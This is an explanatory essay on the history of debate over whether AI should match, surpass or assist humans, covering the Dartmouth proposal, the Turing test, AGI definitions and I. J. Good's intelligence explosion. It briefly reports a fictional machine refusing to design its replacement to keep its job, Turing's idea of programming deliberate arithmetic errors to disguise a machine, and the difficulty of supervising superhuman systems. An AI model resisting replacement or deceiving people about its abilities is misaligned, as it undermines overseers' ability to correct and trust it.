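# Human-Level or Superhuman: The Debate over What AI Research Should Aim For

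## Three aims for AI research: match people, surpass them or assist them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that tries to build machines that can understand language, learn, reason and solve problems. Researchers have pursued it under that name since 1955 without agreeing on how capable the machines should become. Some want to match people by building human-level AI, a system that does the full range of intellectual tasks about as well as a person. Others want to surpass people. A third group wants to assist people, and judges a computer by how much more its user can do with it than without it.

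John McCarthy, the mathematician who named the field, still defended the aim of matching people half a century later. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) described the ultimate effort as writing programs that "solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans". The standard example of the aim of surpassing people is the "ultraintelligent machine", which the British mathematician I. J. Good defined in 1965 as a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described the classic version of the assisting aim in 1960 and called it "man-computer symbiosis". In this arrangement, people set the goals and judge the results while computers do the routine work.

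These aims conflict. In *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy complained that slow progress and the demand to exploit existing results had led many to redefine AI so that people do some of the work a human-level program should do itself. He thought this redefinition held back students especially. Licklider had recommended a similar division of labour.

The aim of matching people is ambiguous. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) separates human-like intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, from human-level intelligence, which reaches comparable results by any means. A system can have either without the other. McCarthy wanted comparable results, and he thought researchers were free to use methods that nobody has observed in people or that need far more computing than people can do.

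### Goals, forecasts and by-products

Writers who discuss machines that equal or outdo people may be describing a design goal, a forecast or a by-product. A design goal is what the builders set out to make. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, whether or not anyone wants it. A by-product is an ability that appears while the builders are pursuing something else. Much confusion about what the pioneers wanted comes from reading their forecasts as goals.

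Predictions about AI can be mistaken for definitions or goals. In a speech in the late 1950s, Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs with Allen Newell, said that machines could already think, learn and create. He predicted that in "a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) quotes this prediction as a definition of general intelligence. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (American Scientist, 2012) reprints a 1961 remark by Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, predicting an era "strongly influenced, and quite possibly dominated, by intelligent problem-solving machines". The remark doesn't show that Minsky wanted machines to dominate.

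A researcher's goal for AI can differ from their forecast. McCarthy's stated goal was human-level intelligence, but when he considered whether an AI system might raise itself to higher and higher intelligence by thinking about AI, he answered "I think yes". He added that no existing system was advanced enough to begin this process.

Speed is the clearest example of a superhuman ability that could arise as a by-product of aiming for human level. McCarthy observed that computer programs already have plenty of speed and memory but lack intellectual mechanisms that their designers do not yet understand. If designers supplied those mechanisms with the aim of only matching people, the finished program would probably still be faster than people because the hardware was already fast. Anyone who aims for human level therefore has to take into account the possibility of exceeding it.

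### Better at one task, or better at all of them

Superhuman performance, meaning results better than the best people achieve, is as old as the electronic computer. In the 1940s people called the new machines "giant brains" solely for their arithmetic. But a machine can be unbeatable at arithmetic and still be unable to do anything else.

The same point is less obvious in games, because people regard skill at chess or checkers as a sign of a good mind. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would require general intelligence. But as Roitblat explains, programmers won by reducing chess to searching a tree of moves and countermoves, which computers had methods for. This was possible because chess is a well-structured problem, with a known starting state, a fixed set of legal moves and a definite test for success. Searching such a tree doesn't help a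 program with problems that lack this structure.

Chinook, a checkers program that Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta began in 1989, got its strength from deep search and from stored knowledge that was all about checkers. By 1994 it was searching at least 19 moves deep, counting each side's move separately. It had a library of 60,000 openings and a database with the outcome of every position of eight or fewer pieces, about 444 billion in all. In 1992 it lost to Marion Tinsley, the best human player of the era, by four games to two with 33 draws. In their 1994 rematch, the first six games were drawn before illness forced Tinsley to withdraw, and Chinook took the title by forfeit. In 2007 Schaeffer's group finished the computation showing that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

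McCarthy thought such victories were nearly irrelevant. He wrote that chess programs substitute large amounts of computation for understanding, and he compared contests between them to races between fruit flies bred by geneticists. American Scientist cites Schaeffer's counterpoint that brute-force search has also proved productive in bioinformatics and optimization. This is a good argument for the method, which people can adapt to new fields, but the original chess programs still only play chess.

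A widely used scheme from Google DeepMind turns the distinction into a grid. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI", rates systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with broad ability, which some authors define as equal to people and others as better. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds. A "competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one at the 90th and a "virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms all humans. In the version of the grid in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), the narrow superhuman box contains the chess program Stockfish, the game-player AlphaZero and AlphaFold, which predicts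 the shapes of proteins. The general superhuman box is labelled "artificial superintelligence" and was empty at that date.

The grid has only two columns, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection to this from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who treat generality as a matter of degree and propose five levels of it. They seem right, because a system that surpassed every person in forty fields but failed in a forty-first wouldn't fit well in either column.

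### The founders and the Dartmouth proposal

At first, only a few people argued over these aims. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed his imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. The same year Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, wrote two papers on programming a computer to play chess. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) traces the origins of AI research to these papers. Shannon's work inspired the young McCarthy, and the two edited a volume of papers together. Shannon insisted on a modest title, *Automata Studies*. McCarthy found many of the contributions pedestrian. He recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that when he named his own summer project, he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast", so he chose "artificial intelligence".

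In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester, who managed information research at IBM, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a two-month study by ten men at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They estimated the cost at $13,500, and the foundation granted $7,500.

The study rested on the conjecture that learning, and everything else that makes up intelligence, could in theory be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". Someone would first describe a mental ability exactly, and a programmer would then turn the description into instructions. On this view, the main difficulty is a lack of knowledge. McCarthy and colleagues conceded that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small for the higher functions of the brain, but they said the major obstacle was "our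 inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans, and improve themselves". They listed seven topics, including networks of artificial neurons, the efficiency of calculations, and the possible role of randomness in creative thought.

The proposal does not set human level as a limit. It mentions people as the example of intelligence to be simulated and as the only ones who can now solve certain problems, and the word "now" implies that this may change. The paragraph on self-improvement sets no limit either. It suggests that a truly intelligent machine will probably engage in "activities which may best be described as self-improvement" and that the question deserves abstract study.

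Rochester's research plan goes furthest toward surpassing people. He was interested in problems "for which no individual in the culture has a solution", such as open questions in science, and he expected a machine to need randomness "to overcome the shortsightedness and prejudices of the programmer". But he framed his question as one about originality, and he never proposed a machine superior to people in general. The proposal contains neither a plan for superintelligence, the current word for AI far beyond people in nearly all intellectual work, nor a promise to stop at human level.

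McCarthy later remembered more agreement about the goal. In lecture slides, McCarthy (2004) claimed that "all the early workers in AI took human level as the goal" and that limited industrial goals arrived only in the 1970s. His recollection is first-hand evidence, but he wrote it nearly fifty years later for a talk urging the field to return to human-level AI, and the text he signed in 1955 is vaguer about the goal.

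The summer of 1956 produced little. By McCarthy's account, most participants came for short stays that did not all overlap and did no real joint work. Only two groups had results from running programs. Newell, Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw brought the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia*. Arthur Samuel of IBM had a checkers program that learned from its wins and losses and began beating him quite early.

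Newell and Simon first ran their General Problem Solver in 1957. They meant it to solve problems the way a person would, and it relied on heuristics, efficient rules of thumb that can fail. By 1959 Herbert Gelernter at IBM had a program that proved geometry theorems.

Early AI research had few researchers and few sponsors. The US Air Force, through the RAND Corporation, a think tank it had set up, paid for nearly all the work on the Logic Theorist. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, McCarthy and Minsky started their AI project with a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, in return for helping to supervise six graduate students. IBM lost interest, and an internal report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI. Large-scale funding came only after 1962, when ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, opened an office for computing.

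### Why the choice of aim matters

The aim determines what researchers measure. Researchers who want to match people need a test that covers the breadth of human ability, so *A Definition of AGI* (2025) divides cognition into ten components, each worth 10% of the score. Those who want to surpass people need tasks on which the best human result is known, and the choice of tasks becomes contentious. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that performance is only as general as the set of tasks, and that whoever makes the claim picks the set.

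Testing whether a machine assists people requires another comparison, between people who have the machine and people who do not. Goh and colleagues (2024) made both kinds of comparison in a medical study, which measured the diagnoses of a language model working alone against those of two groups of physicians, one with access to the model and one without. Roitblat objects that the researchers had spent considerable time refining their instructions to the model, while the physicians wrote theirs in minutes. On his reading, the study compared prompts, and the model's apparent advantage over the doctors came partly from the skill of the researchers who wrote its instructions.

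Aims also attract money and careers, sometimes for poor reasons. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "goal lottery" for cases where incentives or luck lead a field to adopt a goal that its merits do not justify. One of its examples is OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work. The paper argues that this definition reduces scientific and social questions to economic ones. It prefers many specific goals to a single grand one, but suggests "supporting and benefiting human beings" if the field must have a unifying goal. That goal is attractive but so broad that someone building a superintelligence to cure diseases could adopt it without changing their work.

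Training also depends on the aim. A system that learns to reproduce human examples has human performance as its target, while one that learns from winning and losing does not. Samuel's program, which sometimes played against itself, already learned partly from winning and losing.

The hardest problem is supervising machines that are more capable than people. McCarthy and colleagues called a problem well-defined if a machine can test mechanically whether a proposed answer is valid. When such a test exists, people can supervise a machine that far surpasses them. For example, they can see who won a game of checkers without being able to play as well as Chinook. Many practical problems have no such test, so a supervisor who knows less than the machine may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues on grounds of control for building narrow systems, as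 well as general systems of roughly human ability under guaranteed human control, but not full AGI or superintelligence.

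## Human ability as the yardstick

To claim that a machine has reached human level, researchers need a way to compare it with people. They have tried several methods, which differ in how they treat a machine that outperforms people. Only some of them measure the extra ability. In the Turing test, the best-known method, a machine can fail by performing too well, because this can reveal that it isn't human.

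### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and the man tries to cause a mistake. A machine then takes the man's part, and it does well if the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, so the machine competes with a man to seem human.

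Turing expected that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questioning. Guessing would give a 50% chance. He was therefore predicting that a machine would often fool people in a short conversation, which is a much weaker claim than that nobody could tell it from a person.

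The game penalises a machine for being better than a human. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about 30 seconds, receives the answer 105621. The correct total is 105721. Turing explains later in the paper that "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic would give a machine away, so its programmers would have it make deliberate mistakes.

Turing raised what he called "a very strong" objection to his imitation game, that a machine might do something that deserves the name of thinking but is very different from what a person does. He replied that we needn't worry about this if some machine can play the game well. Success in the game is therefore good evidence of thinking, though a machine that fails might still be able to think.

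Outside the imitation game, Turing did not treat human ability as a limit on machines. Answering an argument from mathematical logic, he wrote that some people might be cleverer than any given machine, but that "there might be other machines cleverer again, and so on". He also hoped that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields", though he didn't say which should win.

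### Programs as theories of human thinking

Newell and Simon instead compared how machines and people solve problems. From the autumn of 1955, Newell aimed to model the human mind by computer simulation, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997). *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) explained that a program consists of elementary steps and exact rules for combining them, so anyone who runs it can see what behaviour follows. If the program has difficulty with the same problems as people, and the same hints help it, it is a candidate theory of how they think. By this standard, a program that solved every problem instantly would be a bad theory of human thinking, however useful it was.

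Their test case was the Logic Theorist. They gave it the axioms of *Principia* and then 52 theorems from the book in their printed order, and let it use each theorem it proved in later proofs. It proved 38 of them, about half in less than a minute each. They then erased what it had proved and gave it one of the later theorems by itself. It failed to prove this theorem, which had taken it about ten seconds in the first run. With one earlier theorem restored as a hint, it succeeded in fifteen minutes. Newell and colleagues wrote that people in a laboratory respond to order and hints in the same way, but their comparison was only qualitative. They had built the program to prove theorems and had not fitted it to data about people.

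Newell and colleagues thought the most important evidence that the Logic Theorist resembled a human solver was that it found proofs at all. This is a weak argument. Roitblat, writing about language models, points out that inferring the method from the success is a logical fallacy, because different methods can solve the same problem. Newell and colleagues had heard this objection and replied that the only other method anyone had fully specified was exhaustive search, which would need hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. That reply held only until somebody found another method. McCarthy (1971), in *Possible Forms of Intelligence*, reported that most work on theorem proving by then used resolution, a rule of inference that the logician J. A. Robinson had designed for machines.

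### The predictions of 1957

*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) contains the speech in which Simon forecast machines whose range would match that of the human mind. Simon delivered it on 14 November 1957 at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, whose members applied mathematics to planning and management. He told them their methods worked only on well-structured problems, while executives mostly face ill-structured ones. For example, an executive drafting a sick-leave policy is looking for words and has no quantity to maximise. Simon thought heuristic programs were beginning to deal with such problems.

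Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the four predictions he attached to this claim. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion (unless the rules barred it), discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that, by then, most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

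These predictions use human ability in different ways. A world champion has to beat everyone, so the chess prediction is about superhuman performance in one task. Human experts would judge whether the theorem was important and the music beautiful. The psychology prediction is about simulating people. None of the four would show that a machine had the full range of human ability, and Simon gave no date for achieving that.

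A reply in the same journal, *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism", which is never to make negative predictions. The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The theorem prediction arguably came closer to being right. McCarthy described how a mathematician reading a computer's output noticed that one of its formulas settled an open conjecture in lattice theory, a branch of algebra. McCarthy didn't know whether the program could have proved the conjecture directly.

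In an email exchange between Rapaport and Simon (1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in an equivalent position he would make them again. He added that they had nothing to do with the Turing test. He was right about the direction of research, but his dates were poor guides to when anything would happen.

### Armer's continuum

Paul Armer, who ran the computing department at RAND, defended AI research against its critics in *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*, a 1960 RAND paper reprinted in the 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought*. He tried to move past the argument over whether machines really think by proposing that intelligence is a continuum with many dimensions.

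If intelligence is a continuum, a machine can have a little of it or a lot, and no line separates thinking from mere calculation. Because intelligence has many dimensions, a machine can also be far ahead of people in one and far behind in another, as the "giant brains" of the 1940s were.

The game programs that McCarthy surveyed in 1971 varied so much in skill that it would have been pointless to ask whether computers played board games at human level. A program for kalah, a game of capturing stones, beat every human player that he and his colleagues could find. Samuel's checkers program beat most ordinary players but lost five of six games to the US champion and drew the other. The best chess program played at class C, an amateur level, and the Go program played "extremely badly". Looking ahead through moves and replies was enough to win at kalah, but Go allows nearly 47 million sequences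 in the first three moves (361 × 360 × 359). Human players divide the board into regions and study each separately, which programmers did not yet know how to reproduce.

Armer described AI research as pushing machines further out in this continuum, which gives the research a direction but no endpoint. On this view, human ability is a set of positions, one in each dimension, that machines may pass at different times.

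He compared the situation with flight. Aeroplanes and birds both fly, but aeroplanes go faster and carry more, while birds can land on a twig. Engineers had no reason to stop at the speed of the fastest bird, and most people would say an aeroplane flies even though its wings don't flap. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because speed and altitude can be measured without reference to birds, whereas many mental abilities can only be measured by comparison with people.

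Armer also saw that a machine of roughly human sophistication would keep its advantage in speed and memory, and concluded that it would approach "super-human" status. Progress therefore would not naturally stop at human level, a point Minsky also made in 1966. McCarthy wrote that once we have human-level intelligence, we can get more intellectual work than the whole human race does "just by using faster computers and larger memories".

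Suppose an AI system is exactly as good as one human researcher, works 50 times as fast and runs in 1,000 copies. In a year it would do 50 × 1,000 = 50,000 researcher-years of work, although no copy would ever have an idea that the human researcher couldn't have had.

This calculation leaves out experiments, which take the same time however fast the researcher works. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the year waiting for cells to grow or equipment to finish a run. The rest of the work goes 50 times faster, so a year's work now takes 0.1 + 0.9/50 = 0.118 of a year. Each copy is then about 8.5 times as fast as a person, and 1,000 copies do roughly 8,500 researcher-years of work each year, less than a fifth of the original total.

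The calculation also leaves out the work of dividing the task among the copies and combining their results. The copies may share errors too. A thousand researchers with different training are likely to notice different things when they check a proof, but a thousand copies of one system may all miss the same step. McCarthy made a related point when he wrote that computers have very little to say to each other unless their databases differ substantially.

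A more basic doubt is whether the first human-level machine would be faster than a person. Turing estimated that the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. Armer saw this speed as a surplus, but Turing saw it as a "margin of safety" that could cover losses of speed elsewhere. If matching human thinking takes an enormous amount of computing, the first machine to do it could use up the whole margin and be slower than a person. Armer's conclusion would then have to wait for better hardware or more efficient programs, but that delay gives no reason to think that progress would stop at human level.

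Experts have disagreed about how long the step beyond human level would take. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked respondents to assume a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and then to estimate the chance of a machine that greatly surpasses every human in most professions. The median answer was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. Participants in AGI conferences, who made up 72 of the 170 respondents, gave higher medians of 15% and 90%, so the overall figures lean towards the views of people already committed to the idea. Among the 29 respondents from a list of the most-cited AI researchers, the medians were lower, at 5% within two years, but still 50% within thirty.

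### Measures that leave people out

If human level is only a set of positions along the way, researchers might do better to study intelligence without reference to people. In 1971, McCarthy wrote that AI studies intellectual mechanisms "as independently as we can" of the particular ways humans carry out intellectual activity. He thought the problem largely determines the mechanism, so a person, a machine and a Martian who all played chess well would have to search and break a position into parts in similar ways.

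McCarthy still found people useful as a source of ideas. His example was the alpha-beta heuristic, in which a player stops examining a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than a move already considered. He claimed that all human players do this, yet the first people to write game programs didn't realize their programs needed it. Other mechanisms, such as finding stored items by computing their address, had no obvious human counterpart.

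In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, Hayes and Ford (1995) argued that passing the imitation game "is not a sensible goal" for AI, and that loyalty to Turing's 1950 vision had become harmful to the field. They found it ironic that the cognitive science he had tried to create must now reject the research goal he had given it. Their complaint is stronger against the test as a goal than against the test as an argument. A laboratory that set out to pass it would have to spend effort on disguise, such as deliberate errors in arithmetic, which would teach it nothing about how to solve problems.

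Turing's readers may be partly to blame for this yardstick. *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* points out that he always wrote of a "game" and that commentators turned it into a "test", as if he had meant it to define intelligence. The essay objects that such a test can't show partial success. This is slightly unfair, since the proportion of interrogators who guess wrong is a graded score, though an engineer can't tell from that score which ability is missing.

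Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a replacement that doesn't mention people at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they expressed the definition as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The agent, π, is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment μ responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The set E contains every environment that a computer program could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) measures the complexity of μ as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference computer. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight than complex ones. Adding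 up the weighted rewards over all the environments in E gives Υ(π), the agent's intelligence.

An environment that needs a 5-bit program has a weight of 1/32, while one that needs 15 bits has a weight of 1/32,768. An agent that raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.0125 to its intelligence score in the first environment and about 0.000012 in the second. A program that does well only in a single complex environment, such as chess, therefore scores very low.

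The measure's maximum is defined without reference to people. It is the score of AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had described earlier and that no real computer could run. A human would score somewhere below it, and a machine could pass the human score without crossing any special threshold. The measure gives Armer's continuum the unit it lacked, but reduces all his dimensions to one number.

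Nobody can compute the number exactly. No program can find K(μ) for every environment, because a shorter program might be among those still running, and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever finish. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Researchers can estimate it by sampling short programs and cutting off the ones that run too long, but the estimate then depends on their choices. Even the exact value depends on the reference computer, since an environment that is short to describe on one machine may be long on another. The formula makes the idea of intelligence beyond human level precise, but a laboratory can't use it to find out whether its latest system has reached that level.

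### Definitions of AGI since 2023

People who need to rate actual systems have gone back to comparing them with humans. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which Legg himself co-wrote, rates systems against percentiles of skilled adults. The ratings depend only on what a system can do, not on how it does it, so they do not draw on the kind of evidence that Newell and Simon collected.

A scale based on the percentage of people an AI system outperforms can't rank systems that outperform everyone. A chess program that narrowly beats the world champion and another that beats that program in every game would both be placed at the top level, "superhuman". Chess ratings avoid this problem because they are calculated from the results of games, so they can keep rising as long as one player can beat another. But this method requires contestants who can play each other and a clear winner, and much of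 what people do for a living doesn't meet those conditions.

At the lower levels, it is hard to decide whom to compare the machine with. Müller and Bostrom avoided the phrase "human-level" in their questionnaire because they expected it to provoke resistance, and wrote "a typical human" instead. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. "Skilled adults" is a higher standard but hardly a more exact one, since someone still has to decide who counts as skilled at each task.

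*A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult as its yardstick. Its ten components come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists derived from decades of human test results. Because the components count equally, a system can't make up for a poor memory by excelling at mathematics. Unlike in the imitation game, a system isn't penalized for superhuman mathematics, but it can't score above the maximum for any component. The scheme is therefore a reasonable test of whether a machine has the breadth of a person, but it doesn't measure how far a machine has surpassed one.

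Roitblat had argued several months earlier that human intelligence tests can't measure the intelligence of machines in any case. When the psychologist Alfred Binet devised his tests for the Paris schools, he couldn't observe intelligence directly, so he looked for abilities that accompany it in children, such as language skills and following directions. A large vocabulary is a clue to a child's intelligence because children have to learn words from experience, whereas a language model's designer sets its vocabulary in advance. Test scores also reflect practice. According to the College Board, 20 hours of practice raises a student's score on the SAT, the American college entrance test, by 115 points, and a language model has had access to far more practice material than any student could memorise.

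This is a serious objection to reading a machine's score as if it were a person's. We can expect a student who does well on a vocabulary test to have other abilities too, but we can't assume the same of a machine. The objection is weaker against *A Definition of AGI* than against a single IQ score, because the paper uses ten separate components and doesn't rely on one ability to predict the rest. But each component's questions still have to represent a whole field of ability, and they may no longer do so if the machine has been trained on similar questions.

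The definitions also differ on where AGI begins. *A Definition of AGI* sets the threshold at matching a well-educated adult, while OpenAI's definition requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work. For example, a system that matched people at every task without surpassing them at any would meet only the first definition. A system that lacked one of the ten components would fail the first but could still meet the second, if most paid work didn't require that component. Two laboratories could therefore each be correct in announcing AGI by their own definitions, despite having built quite different systems.

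Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give this as one reason not to treat AGI as the field's main goal. They call it an "illusion of consensus", in which a shared word hides that researchers want different things. They prefer specific goals, each of which would have its own yardstick. Developers of a system that reads X-rays could measure how many tumours it misses and aim for zero, whether or not any radiologist has achieved that. Human performance would still matter, since a hospital deciding whether to buy the system would want to know if it misses fewer tumours than the hospital's radiologists do.

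## I. J. Good's case for an ultraintelligent machine

Armer saw no natural stopping point at human level. Good argued that researchers should deliberately go past it, because a machine that surpassed people at every kind of thinking would also be better at designing machines. He developed this argument in three papers between 1959 and 1965. Later writers usually begin with one paragraph from the last paper when they discuss the "intelligence explosion", the rapid growth in ability that would follow once machines design better machines.

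Good came to the subject from codebreaking. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, as the main statistician under Turing, the chess champion Hugh Alexander and the mathematician Max Newman in turn. After three years at Manchester University, he worked at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, from 1948 to 1959, and then spent three years at the Admiralty Research Laboratory. From 1962 to 1964 he was a consultant to the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US Defense Department. He then moved to Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, and in 1967 to Virginia Tech. He drafted the 1965 paper in April 1963 and revised it in May 1964, and he thanked a typist at the institute for her work on it. Despite his background in defence, he based his case for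 the machine on science and survival, not weapons.

### The "explosion" of 1959

IBM hired Good for a few weeks in 1958 and 1959, partly to evaluate the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had devised. In the simplest version, a grid of sensory points sends signals through random connections to a layer of units, and each unit feeds one of two responses. When the experimenter reinforces a response, the units that produced it have more influence the next time. Rosenblatt wanted a machine that would learn to tell squares from circles without anyone programming a definition of either.

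In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) was sceptical of the perceptron results so far. Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and Good listed the choice of a good name among Rosenblatt's main contributions. But Good thought the perceptron approach was reasonable, because engineers might be able to copy the brain's structure without understanding it.

Near the end of the lecture, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. Once somebody had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. Good added that this might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race,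 depending on how the machines handled the problem.

Good also expected the change to be abrupt. He thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so there would be little time between having no very good machine and having a great many. He valued work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

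The premise about critical size has turned out to be wrong, because programs with narrow abilities became useful long before any machine had broad ones. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, cites R1, a program that configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. The transition that Good wanted to lengthen has already lasted decades, though this doesn't show how quickly its last stage would pass.

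### From a lizard to a "baby Newton"

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good divided the path to such a machine into stages. He thought the main problem was probably to build a machine with the latent intelligence, or capacity to learn, of a small lizard, even though it could not play draughts at all. A lizard is handicapped by its small brain, so with many times the money, the builders could probably match the latent intelligence of a human baby. For a small percentage more, they could build "the baby Newton and better". They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design a far more economical and larger one.

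Good based this order of difficulty on evolution, which took billions of years to produce a baby but spent only about a million of them on human forms. If the time a step took shows how hard it is, most of the difficulty had been overcome by the time lizards evolved. But time is a weak guide to difficulty, because the pace of evolution depended on what helped animals survive, and an engineer may find the same steps easy or hard for other reasons. Good himself had called evolution "extremely wasteful and blind" in 1959.

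The step from an ordinary baby to Newton matters more for the question of what AI research should aim for. Newton's brain was presumably much like other people's in size and construction, so a machine with his ability should cost little more to build than one with ordinary ability. On this view, anyone who can afford a human-level machine can also afford a better one, and has little reason to stop at human level.

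Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978, twenty years after his IBM lecture. Muehlhauser transcribes Good's cost estimate as 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or roughly $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. Good said he set the figure so high because the human cerebral cortex has some 10 billion neurons. The central estimate comes to about five cents per neuron. He thought even this might be too much, since electronic components would soon work a million times as fast as neurons.

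Good defined an "explosive" development in science as one "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Such growth could later slow down, so evidence that machine ability must eventually level off wouldn't by itself prove him wrong.

He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling, but he allowed that there might be one. In that case, people would have to make do with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for finding information, translating, and writing music and poetry that seemed uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. The hope of explosive progress would then rest on specially bred men and women.

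### The argument of 1965

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design machines better than itself. An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided they can keep it under control.

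By Good's definition, the machine would be a better designer than any person, but it might still be unable to design something better than itself. It would bring more ability to its redesign than its human builders had, but the task would also be harder if they had already made the easy improvements. Good's conclusion requires ability to grow at least as fast as the difficulty of the next improvement, and he offered no argument that it would.

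Another gap lies in the words "any man". Thousands of specialists contribute to the design of a large computer, and a machine could far surpass each of them but still do worse than the whole group. Good had an answer in his 1962 chapter, where he proposed that machines should communicate so closely that they act as one, which would give them an advantage over human committees that rely on speech. But this requires many machines, or one very large one, which adds to the cost.

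Good addressed the objection that a machine might refuse to design its own replacement. In a science fiction story he had read, a machine refused because it did not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment, so it would not have to create a rival.

The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden raised an economic objection on British television in August 1962. He said there was no point in building a machine only as intelligent as a person, because it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that at double the cost the machine could be ultraintelligent. He said Bowden's remark showed that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion.

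This exchange contains Good's most direct argument against aiming to match people. If human-level AI costs more than a human and does no more, only a machine that surpasses people repays the investment. The argument depends on the machine remaining expensive. Once people can copy a human-level program cheaply, it may be worth having even if no copy surpasses a person. Good's figure of double the cost is also a much less confident guess than the "small percentage" he had allowed three years earlier for the step from baby to baby Newton.

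Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) later made the same claim more cautiously. Good had written "unquestionably", but their paper, *Intelligence Explosion*, reviewed the evidence for "a good chance" that vastly superhuman AI would follow human-level AI in this way. Their version also has to start from a machine that is only as good as a person, rather than from Good's machine that already far surpasses everyone.

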